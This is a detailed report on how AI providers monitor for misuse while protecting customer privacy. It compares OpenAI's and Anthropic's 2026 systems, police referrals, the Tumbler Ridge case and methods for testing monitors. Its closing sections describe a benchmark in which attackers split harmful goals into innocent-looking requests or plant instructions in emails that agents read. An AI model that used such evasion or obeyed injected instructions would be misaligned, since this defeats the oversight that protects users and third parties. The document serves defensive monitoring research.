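OpenAI has two other arrangements with similar names but different terms. It can also declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying the customer in writing.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Whether OpenAI's staff may read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | No, unless the customer shares it | OpenAI has approved the customer, which has set up its own storage |
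| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | No, unless the law requires it | OpenAI has made a model ineligible for ZDR for that customer |
| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if classifiers detect a possible violation | Yes, for the content detected | OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk |

Private Retention, previously called Eyes Off, covers flagged content and a sample of requests. OpenAI's promise about staff access therefore still applies when content moves from the customer's storage to OpenAI's, but the customer loses physical custody. In August, OpenAI was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI describes Private Retention as encrypted but doesn't say who holds the keys, so a customer would need to ask before treating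 the two as equivalent.

Safety Retention is much closer to ordinary abuse monitoring. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare agreement process patient information under either retention arrangement. If a hospital used Safety Retention and an employee pasted a discharge letter above a request for help with an attack, an OpenAI reviewer could lawfully see the letter.

ZDR is available for text, embeddings, speech transcription and some other features, while the two retention options cover only three of OpenAI's text interfaces. None of them covers uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own data. A company with ZDR can therefore still leave documents with OpenAI through one of these features.

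### Private Inference

Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and replies from OpenAI's software as well as its staff, even while the model processes them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that Private Inference runs the model in hardware similar to the secure enclaves Apple uses for its own cloud requests.

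OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the launch date or the price when the test began, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The project's leader said that OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand the test.

It is therefore unclear where the safety checks run. A monitor outside the protected hardware could not read the text without breaking the promise, so any text monitor or probe on the model's activations would have to run inside. To compare sessions, the protected software could save encrypted records in the customer's storage, and only other approved software in protected hardware could open them. The alert could then consist of a category and severity, as it does now.

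OpenAI sells Private Inference and Private Safety Processing together as Private Intelligence, so a combination like this is plausible. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that they offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. OpenAI has not published the design, so customers in the test have no public account of how the monitoring fits into the system.

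### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. It still requires customers to keep prompts and replies from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, but they can now keep them in their own cloud storage. The process works as follows:

1. Anthropic transfers each prompt and reply to the customer's Amazon or Google storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records can also include the model's reasoning.
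2. The customer controls the encryption keys, the access policy and the audit logs.
3. Anthropic's software scans the records for patterns across a rolling window of traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. When it finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. This contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or replies.
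5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. On Anthropic's own platform, it should respond within seven calendar days, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

In its September announcement, Anthropic emphasised that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the company cannot access the data behind the alert.

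Who operates the software depends on where the customer buys the service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data stays within its environment. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has to trust Amazon to run Anthropic's monitor as described, but does not have to send the text to Anthropic.

Anthropic's system stores far more text than OpenAI's. It would keep all 40 messages from the hospital session for 30 days, while Private Safety Processing would keep only the two dangerous ones and perhaps two others. If an attack consists of ten requests that each look harmless, the complete record lets Anthropic's monitor compare all ten instead of relying on a sample to include two of them. Neither company has published detection rates that would show how much this helps.

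Exame reports that the safety records are stored in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. This helps an employee who has asked the model about depression and does not want the hospital's administrators to find out. But a Safety Case identifies transcripts by number, so the security team needs another way to see what they contain, such as the hospital's own application logs. A hospital without such logs should find out how it would investigate a case before one arises.

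Turow described occasional 15-minute scans, so a reply may reach the user well before the software connects it with earlier ones. In the meantime, Anthropic's real-time safeguards continue to check individual requests. Anthropic did not say in September how long the rolling window is, but the software cannot compare a new request with records that the customer deleted at the end of the 30 days.

### What Anthropic's beta covers in December 2026

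Eligible organisations can use the beta through Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, and the version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic plans to add Microsoft Foundry. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system privately before the beta opened. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage, for reading and writing data, and for managing keys.

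On Anthropic's own platform, the safeguards cover requests through the Messages API, its standard interface for sending text to Claude. Abdullahi reports that they don't cover uploaded files, batch results, the containers in which Claude runs code, or session data from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. The last exclusion is a problem because agents that work for long periods are among the main reasons for monitoring across sessions.

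The beta also excludes workspaces in HIPAA mode, a setting for customers who must comply with the US law on health-record privacy. A US hospital that needs this mode for its discharge letters cannot use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for them yet, although healthcare was one of the industries Anthropic consulted.

### The two systems side by side

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
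|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Phased rollout since September | Public beta since November |
| Storage | Referred and sampled interactions, in the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage for 30 days | All covered prompts and replies, in the customer's Amazon or Google storage for 30 days |
| Keys | With the customer's key added, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record | The customer controls the keys |
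| Software access | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's monitor, which the cloud company operates on Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| Alert recipient | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets a category and severity | The customer gets a Safety Case, and Anthropic gets an alert without the content |
| Human review | By the customer | By the customer |
| Appeal | The customer can choose to share relevant content with OpenAI | The customer reports its findings to Anthropic |
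| Exceptions | Images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review, and customers under Safety Retention | Uploaded files, batch results, code containers, managed agent sessions and HIPAA-mode workspaces |
| Users not covered | Consumers on Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Consumers on Free, Pro and Max plans |

Consumers are the largest group without these protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. So someone who asks about a diagnosis through a personal account has weaker protection from human review than a bank employee who asks the same question through the bank's account.

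In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since adopted much the same approach as OpenAI. The main remaining difference is how much text the customer has to store.

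### Software that can still read everything

The main criticism of both systems is that the provider's software still reads the content. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, describes Anthropic's system as closer to zero custody than to zero retention, because Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read data it no longer holds. Convective makes a similar point about OpenAI, whose promise covers its "personnel" but not its systems.

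OpenAI says that its staff have no access to the content even when the software flags something, and that the software passes on only a narrow signal. Staff would not have a copy of the customer's keys for content held under those keys on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Private Inference, if it works as intended, would shut out the company's ordinary software as well as its staff.

Anthropic answers that it cannot detect attacks across sessions without some stored data to compare. It lets the provider access the content only for automated safety monitoring, does not train models or classifiers on it, and lets customers log access to their storage. Gogia supports the technical part of this argument, saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of the past.

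These answers are reasonable, but they depend on the software doing only what the company describes. A hospital can see in its audit log that the monitor opened a record at 3 a.m., but not whether the monitor then copied a patient's name elsewhere. Gogia considers verification harder than building the system. Attestation would help, particularly if published code limited each result to a fixed set of categories and severities.

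Customer-held keys improve on the June rule. An intruder who copies the encrypted records cannot read them without the keys, and a customer that no longer trusts the provider can revoke access. But the keys protect records only in storage, because the software has to decrypt a record to judge it. A hospital that doesn't want any machine at the provider to read its patients' details would have to wait for something like Private Inference or run a model on its own computers.

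Separate storage also makes it harder to detect attacks spread across many accounts. The method described earlier for catching them groups similar requests from all users. If each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys, software must first bring together their text or embeddings of it. The provider could compare alerts instead, but two alerts both labeled "cyberattack, high" give little evidence that the same people are behind them.

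### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Sending the flag to the customer works well when the customer and the provider want the same thing. If an employee attacks an insurer, the hospital wants to know and can discipline the employee. If a thief is using the hospital's credentials, the hospital is a victim and can cancel those credentials. If an agent has entered a database without permission, the hospital has good reason to stop it.

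The arrangement fails when the organisation itself is responsible. A company might be a front for an extortion group, or its managers might have ordered the intrusion. The flag then alerts the people it is about, who have no reason to investigate honestly. Even a legitimate business may be reluctant to report misconduct that could bring a lawsuit.

The customer's reply gives the provider very little evidence of whether the customer is responsible, because honest and dishonest customers usually give the same one. Suppose that 2% of alerts concern an organisation that is itself responsible for the activity. If 90% of the other customers and 98% of the responsible ones would report that the activity was harmless, that reply raises the probability that the customer is responsible only from 2% to 2.2%.

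Neither provider depends entirely on that reply. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, and Anthropic also receives an alert. Both still check individual requests automatically and offer these systems only to eligible organisations. Checking customers' identities before approval should keep out some front companies, but it does not stop an established company whose managers decide to break the law.

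However, acting on a label alone is risky. In the earlier example with two stages of software checks, only 46% of the final flags were correct, so a provider that suspended every flagged account would be wrong more often than right. It could also cut off thousands of hospital staff because of one message. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had explained little about how it would handle false positives. Under OpenAI's published remedy, the customer can appeal and choose to share the relevant content.

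That choice could itself be useful evidence. In the same example, suppose 80% of innocent customers would share the flagged messages when asked, but only 10% of guilty ones would. A refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from 2% to about 8%. This is far too low to justify closing an account, since many honest companies have legal reasons to refuse, but it could justify a closer look or tighter limits on cybersecurity requests.

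A dishonest customer might also share altered messages or delete the records. OpenAI's index could reveal a deletion, because it would point to a record that no longer exists. A provider could detect alterations by keeping a digital fingerprint of each encrypted record. The fingerprint would not reveal the text but would show whether the customer had changed it.

Safety Retention is OpenAI's most direct response to a customer it suspects, because it lets reviewers read content that the classifiers detect. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in advance, so a customer that is misusing the service can stop or switch to another provider. The notice is still worth keeping, because without it no customer could rely on the promise that OpenAI's staff will not read its content.

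For the most serious categories, a better system would let an independent reviewer, whom both sides accept in advance, read only the flagged messages when the provider disputes the customer's explanation. The reviewer would tell the provider whether the explanation holds up, without sharing the text. A hospital would then not have to show patient records to an AI company, and an extortion group could not clear itself. The review would take time to arrange and would expose some harmless text, so the provider should suspend only the dangerous capability during the review, so that the hospital can still write discharge letters.

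## What happens after a flag, and how monitoring can widen

A flag can lead to anything from a refused reply to a police investigation. More serious consequences usually require someone to read more of the conversation, so a provider that masks text well at the first step may still expose most of it by the last step. The rules for each step can also change long after users have accepted them.

### From a refusal to a police report

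The table follows a flag through ChatGPT's consumer service, based on policies that OpenAI published in spring 2026.

| Consequence | Who decides | What else becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Software | Nothing |
| Warning | Software or staff | Nothing, though the user learns of a possible violation |
| Human review | Trained reviewers | The flagged content, the surrounding conversation and relevant earlier behaviour |
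| Account closure | Reviewers | Links to the user's other accounts, which OpenAI may also close |
| Closer investigation | Staff, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | More context, in a small number of cases |
| Report to the police | OpenAI | The user's identity and words, which the police now hold |

Refusing a request doesn't reduce the user's privacy, so refusal should be the only consequence whenever it is enough to prevent the harm. In the hospital session, the model could have refused to help with messages 17 and 31, the two about breaking into the insurer's network, without anyone reading them. But the employee could then have tried another company's model, and the insurer would have had no warning.

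Reviewers can also dismiss a flag. The user may then never learn that a stranger read the conversation, because OpenAI offers notice and appeals for enforcement actions, and no such action follows a dismissed flag. Even after an enforcement action, the company says only that it "may" notify the user.

When OpenAI reports a user to the police, its staff decide whether to disclose the user's content, and no judge reviews the decision. US law allows such disclosures if the provider reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, as de Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. When US police request a user's content, they need a warrant under the policy on government requests that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January. OpenAI also tells the user before handing the content over, unless the law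 forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone.

Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI makes reports to police on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for these reports.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

US law does not let providers decide whether to report one category of content, apparent child sexual abuse material. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of such material to report it as soon as reasonably possible. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. The provider must then preserve the reported material for a year. The largest providers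 face fines of up to $850,000 for knowingly failing to report, and up to $1 million for a repeat offence.

This duty overrides zero data retention (ZDR) because a customer contract cannot cancel a legal obligation, and a provider that deletes evidence can no longer preserve it. That is why OpenAI, which scans images and files on submission, keeps possible abuse images for manual review even under ZDR.

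However, the law does not require providers to search for abuse material. OpenAI's exception to ZDR exists because the company chooses to scan and must report what it finds. A provider whose systems could not read images would have much less to report.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company detects child sexual abuse material and what it does after a flag. Software finds known images by their digital fingerprints, and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looks for new ones. OpenAI reports uploads of this material and attempts to generate it, and bans the user. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI also notifies that company so it can ban them. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

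Masking can still limit what a report reveals. The law lets the provider decide most of what goes in the report, so a provider could include the image, the account details and any messages about the image, but leave out an unrelated conversation about a diagnosis. The duty to preserve material is broader and covers other accessible files that may provide context.

An image of abuse is usually recognisable without the rest of the conversation. It is much harder to decide whether someone who writes about violence intends to commit it.

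### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that software had detected the account in June 2025 and that people had then reviewed it. The reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

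BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports the province's allegations that OpenAI disregarded its reviewers' advice to contact the police and could have prevented the attack.

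The monitor flagged the account and people assessed it, so masking did not cause this failure. Their rule for contacting the police was too strict for the case, and the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. A more accurate monitor would not have changed the decision in June 2025, although finding the second account sooner might have given reviewers another chance.

OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. An earlier version, quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, said the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months before her letter. A case can now meet the criteria even if the user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian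 police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

Canadian law has changed more slowly. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* reports that the bill includes crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, and that its new regulator would take about 18 months to set up. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* notes that the bill leaves key details to later regulations and would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. The bill was still before Parliament in October. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

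Looser criteria will also lead the police to people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers close 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and five of those users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 100 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 1,000, including four of the five. The police then investigate 898 more harmless people to find two more attackers. That may be justified if the police investigate by making a phone call, but not if they carry out an armed search.

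### Banks and child protection as models

De Mello Barreto argues that two older US laws could guide the regulation of misuse monitoring. He focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

One template is the duty to report child sexual abuse material. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but US courts have upheld this duty because companies remain free not to search their users' data. A similar law for AI would require providers to report dangerous misuse that they discover. A central body could then warn other developers, since a banned user can move to another AI model. However, as de Mello Barreto acknowledges, a company could avoid reporting misuse by not looking for it.

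The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions and report transactions above a set amount. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. Under this model, AI providers would have to keep records of particular high-risk patterns.

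Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* adds support for such comparisons, pointing out that banks and health professionals also have legal duties to report danger. She argues that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk.

The bank comparison has several problems:

- **Conversations are more revealing than bank records.** De Mello Barreto notes that US courts have since given stronger protection to emails and phone location data. They consider how revealing the information is, how much it covers and whether people can avoid its collection. He thinks these tests could make blanket monitoring of AI conversations unconstitutional.
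- **Conversations have no equivalent of a cash limit.** Any bank can tell whether a cash payment exceeds $10,000. Whether a message is dangerous depends on context and judgement.
- **Suspicion reports are secret.** US banks must also report merely suspicious activity, which is a closer parallel to flagging a conversation, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. Copying that rule would rule out notice to users and make appeals nearly impossible.
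- **Penalties encourage excessive reporting.** If the law punishes only missed reports, a cautious company will report doubtful cases too.

Courts accepted the child-protection law because it does not require searches. A law that required AI companies to monitor their users could not rely on the same reasoning.

Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a standard for reporting AI conversations to the police would presumably also apply to emails, stored documents and nearly everything else people write, because technology companies handle it all. He would instead require companies to publish their rules for contacting the police and the number of reports they make each year.

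De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that would address part of this. The software would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and the law would prohibit bulk transfers of unflagged conversations. Providers would delete records after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved them, and the police could not use them to pursue lesser offences. Independent boards would check whether the rules were being widened, and users could sue over improper access.

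With those limits, a duty to report a few grave categories is defensible. A duty to keep records is harder to justify, because the provider would have to store text that someone could later use for another purpose.

### How monitoring widens

The law on child sexual abuse material shows how reporting categories grow. Congress passed it in 2008 and ten years later also let providers report abuse that someone appeared to be planning. In 2024, it extended mandatory reporting to child sex trafficking and enticement, lengthened the preservation period from 90 days to a year, and raised the maximum fine for a first offence from $150,000. Each change has a good reason, but evidence of enticement is often a conversation, so providers now have to make harder judgements than they did about images.

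A lower threshold can also affect people whose cases were already closed. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked OpenAI in March 2026 to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police. A provider can do such a review only if it has kept the flagged text.

Secrecy makes these changes hard to see. In April, Solomon said that the government did not understand the "black box" of OpenAI's enforcement threshold. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute was then still negotiating access to the company's protocols. Providers have good reason to keep exact cutoff scores private, because attackers could try to stay just below them. But this does not justify hiding the categories, who receives reports or how many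 reports they make.

Courts can widen access without any change to the monitor. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, a judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs, including those it would normally have deleted. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025) reports that the order covered even temporary ChatGPT chats and responses sent to other companies' software. If a user with no connection to the lawsuit deleted a chat about a diagnosis, OpenAI still had to keep ChatGPT's reply. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, according to TechRound. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect its ZDR customers, whose logs it did not store.

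In the same case, the newspapers wanted a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. OpenAI proposed a form of masking, in which it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January, finding that she had given enough weight to privacy. The logs were to be anonymised, but removing names does not always hide who someone is, as the redacted discharge letter showed.

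A provider's promise to reveal only flagged text therefore does not bind a court. If the records were moved into the customer's storage, as in both 2026 systems, the hospital would probably receive the order instead of the AI company. Either one could be ordered to hand over any conversations it had kept.

### Scanning on people's own devices

The best-known case against this kind of widening is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers wrote after Apple announced its 2021 plan to check photos on users' phones. The paper argues that scanning on devices searches everyone without suspicion or a warrant, and can reach files that people have never shared. Once the software is in place, a government can demand that it look for political material as well as abuse images, and users cannot easily see what it is looking for.

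They also doubt that such scanning would work well. Because the detector runs on the user's device, attackers can study it to evade detection or to create harmless files that trigger false matches. The added software also gives attackers another way into the device.

Apple replied that it would scan only photos being uploaded to its cloud service, use the same list for everyone and refuse government demands to add other material. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at Britain's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agencies, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that designers could manage many of the risks, for example by having several child-protection organisations jointly control the list. These measures make abuse harder, but a promise to refuse is weak protection when a government can change the law. After abandoning the plan, Apple warned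 in 2023 that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Some of these objections also apply when a provider monitors conversations on its own servers.

| Objection | Does it apply on a provider's servers? |
|---|---|
| Software searches everyone without suspicion | Yes |
| Scanning reaches material that people have not shared | Mostly no, although an AI agent may read private files on a user's computer |
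| The provider can add new targets | Yes, and more easily, because users don't have to install an update |
| Users cannot check what the software looks for | Yes, unless the provider publishes the code and proves that it is running |
| Attackers can study the detector | Less, because it stays on the server |
| The scanner makes the user's device less secure | No, but stored conversations give intruders another target |

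Masked monitoring on a server is less intrusive than scanning a phone, but easier to widen unnoticed. Researchers could examine Apple's hash function, but they normally couldn't inspect a monitor that runs only on a provider's machines.

### Comparing the safeguards

Providers already use some safeguards against misuse of their monitoring, but most protect individual users after a decision and do little to stop the rules from expanding.

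| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published categories | Secret additions to what the monitor looks for | Lower thresholds within an existing category |
| Logged access | Staff reading conversations without a good reason | Improper reading that the rules allow, or logs that nobody checks |
| Notice to users | Mistakes that users would otherwise never discover | Cases where a warning would help an attacker |
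| Appeal | Wrongful bans | Dismissed flags, and police reports that nobody can take back |
| Outside approval of rule changes | New categories, recipients and uses of old records | Court orders, or an approving body that depends on the provider |

Providers should notify users about more than bans. They could also tell users when a human reviewer has read their conversation and found nothing wrong, since these users have the strongest claim to an explanation. A provider could delay the notice during an investigation, much as OpenAI delays notice of a government request when a court has ordered secrecy. Publishing the number of these notices would also show the public how often reviewers open harmless conversations.

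Access logs are most useful when someone outside the provider can inspect them. An auditor can see from the logs alone that one employee opened 300 conversations in a day, or that reviewers keep opening whole sessions when the flagged message would have been enough. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is struggling to get even basic records about the Tumbler Ridge case. The commissioner's office first asked OpenAI for information in February and issued an order in September, which OpenAI has asked a court to review.

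Requiring approval from an outside body is the most direct protection against wider monitoring, and the one providers have done the least to develop. A provider should need this approval before it adds a category, sends alerts to a new recipient, lowers the threshold for showing text to a person or rescans old conversations. In an emergency, the provider could make a temporary change that ends after two weeks unless the outside body approves it. Solomon's request to reconsider a year of flags would have been a good case for such a body, which could have limited the review to accounts flagged for possible violence.

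## Testing detection and privacy together

A provider could report high recall from a sensitive monitor and strong privacy from a strict one, even if no single setting achieves both. All the tests should therefore use the same version of the system, in this order:

1. Freeze the model, the monitor, the policy, the threshold and the disclosure rule, and write down in advance which results would count as a failure.
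2. Measure recall at a fixed exposure rate.
3. Plant marked secrets in harmless sessions and try to recover them from the masked view.
4. Try to tell pairs of harmless sessions apart.
5. Compare reviewers' verdicts on masked and full versions of the same cases.
6. Repeat the tests after changing anything that step 1 froze.

Testers can do all of this with invented sessions or ones people agreed to share, so they never have to open a customer's conversations.

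### Recall at a fixed exposure rate

Testers who fix the exposure rate first can compare whole designs as well as monitors. Suppose the provider lets reviewers read at most 1,000 of every million harmless messages. If they open the whole session for each flag, and a typical session has 20 messages, 50 false flags use up the allowance. If they open only the flagged message, the allowance covers 1,000 false flags. The second design allows a much lower threshold, so it should catch more dangerous content with the same monitor.

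The dangerous test cases should include kinds of misuse that the developers left out of training. The harmless cases should resemble real traffic and include many sessions from people whose work looks suspicious, such as network engineers and crime novelists. Testers should report the false positive rate for these groups separately, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for them.

Suppose the monitor catches 180 of 200 dangerous cases. Its measured recall is 90%, but a different 200 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

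(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 85% to 93%. For the service in earlier examples, with 100 dangerous sessions a day, that means between 7 and 15 misses a day.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the testers wrote 20 attacks and reworded each one ten times, the monitor will tend to catch all ten versions of an attack or miss all ten. The result is then closer to 18 out of 20, which gives an interval of 70% to 97%.

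Measuring a low false positive rate takes far more data. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 harmless sessions has a 37% chance of producing no false flags. A test on 100,000 sessions would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate as between 0.08% and 0.12%.

### The October 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, divided into two tracks. In the decomposition track, a user splits a harmful goal into between three and thirteen innocent-looking requests. In the prompt injection track, the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, and the user has done nothing wrong. Both tracks include harmless transcripts for comparison.

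The benchmark also tests timing. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fake email that collects passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor that first flags at message 1 or message 71 gets no credit, because the flag is either too early to be justified or too late to help.

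Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them running on Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, with the false positive rate held to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged at the right time | Injection attacks flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
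| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, read in context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a first model call extracts | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation was the best at flagging decomposition attacks, but it failed on injections, where its false positive rate never fell below 63%. In the injection track, the harmless transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor can therefore tell harmless transcripts from harmful ones by judging the agent's actions, but not by reacting to alarming text.

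The last row is the most encouraging for masked monitoring. One model call picks out quotes from the conversation, and a second call scores them without the rest of the text. This monitor still had the best timing on decomposition attacks. The quotes could also be a starting point for what a reviewer sees. But the first call has to process the whole conversation, and nobody has tested whether its quotes leave out private details.

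Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks were early. Many were on preparatory steps, and one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before any harmful content. An early flag can be useful for pausing an agent, but if it opens text to a reviewer, the reviewer sees harmless messages and little evidence of an attack.

The timing scores are also somewhat too high, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same harmless transcripts that they used to measure false positives. When they set the thresholds on separate transcripts, the share of decomposition attacks that Gemma's monitors flagged at the right time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A provider should use separate data to set thresholds and to measure false positives.

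Other limits make the benchmark a poor guide to performance in a large service. One AI model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools. AI raters marked where harm began in the decomposition track. In a check on 40 transcripts, two raters chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The track has 583 harmless transcripts, so one false flag is a rate of 0.17%, and the track cannot test a monitor at the 0.1% false-flag rate that a large service might need.

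### Requests the model was about to refuse

In a control that matters especially for privacy, Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of the benchmark's 548 harmful transcripts, cut them off at different points, and had the agent refuse to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, it never did anything wrong, but monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies with most of the models tested. The monitor that judged intent usually gave the refusal itself a danger score of at least 8 out of 10.

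Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because they want to know whether monitors respond to what an agent does. A provider looking for misuse might reasonably disagree, because the hospital employee has still tried to break into the insurer's network even if the model refuses to help.

The disclosure rule has to specify how to handle refused requests before anyone runs the test. Under a sensible rule, the system would report only a refused request's category and severity, since the refusal has already prevented the immediate harm and reading the message would add little. Testers should count refused requests separately. Otherwise, a provider could make its recall look better by counting attempts its model had already stopped, while people read conversations that posed no further danger.

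### Planting secrets in harmless sessions

Testers can check privacy by putting an invented private detail in a harmless message and looking for it in everything a given observer receives. For a safety reviewer, that includes the alert, any redacted text or summary, error messages, counts and timing. The customer's security team sees different things, so testers need to check what it receives separately.

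Some secrets should be exact strings, such as an invented patient number, because software can search for them. Others should be facts that a summary could reveal in different words. Suppose testers give each invented patient one of eight diagnoses at random and ask people or a language model to guess it from the masked view. With no information, they would be right about 100 times in 800. If they are right 130 times, the masked view is almost certainly leaking, because luck would produce a result that high only about once in 1,000 tests. The rest of the session must give no hint of the diagnosis, or a good guess from the patient's age and symptoms will look like a leak.

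Where testers put the secrets matters more than how many they plant. A monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate will flag only about three of 3,000 ordinary sessions, so a test that used only those sessions would barely exercise the redaction and summary software, where a leak is most likely. In many of the trials, testers should therefore force a flag by placing the secret close to a dangerous request, as with the discharge letter above message 17.

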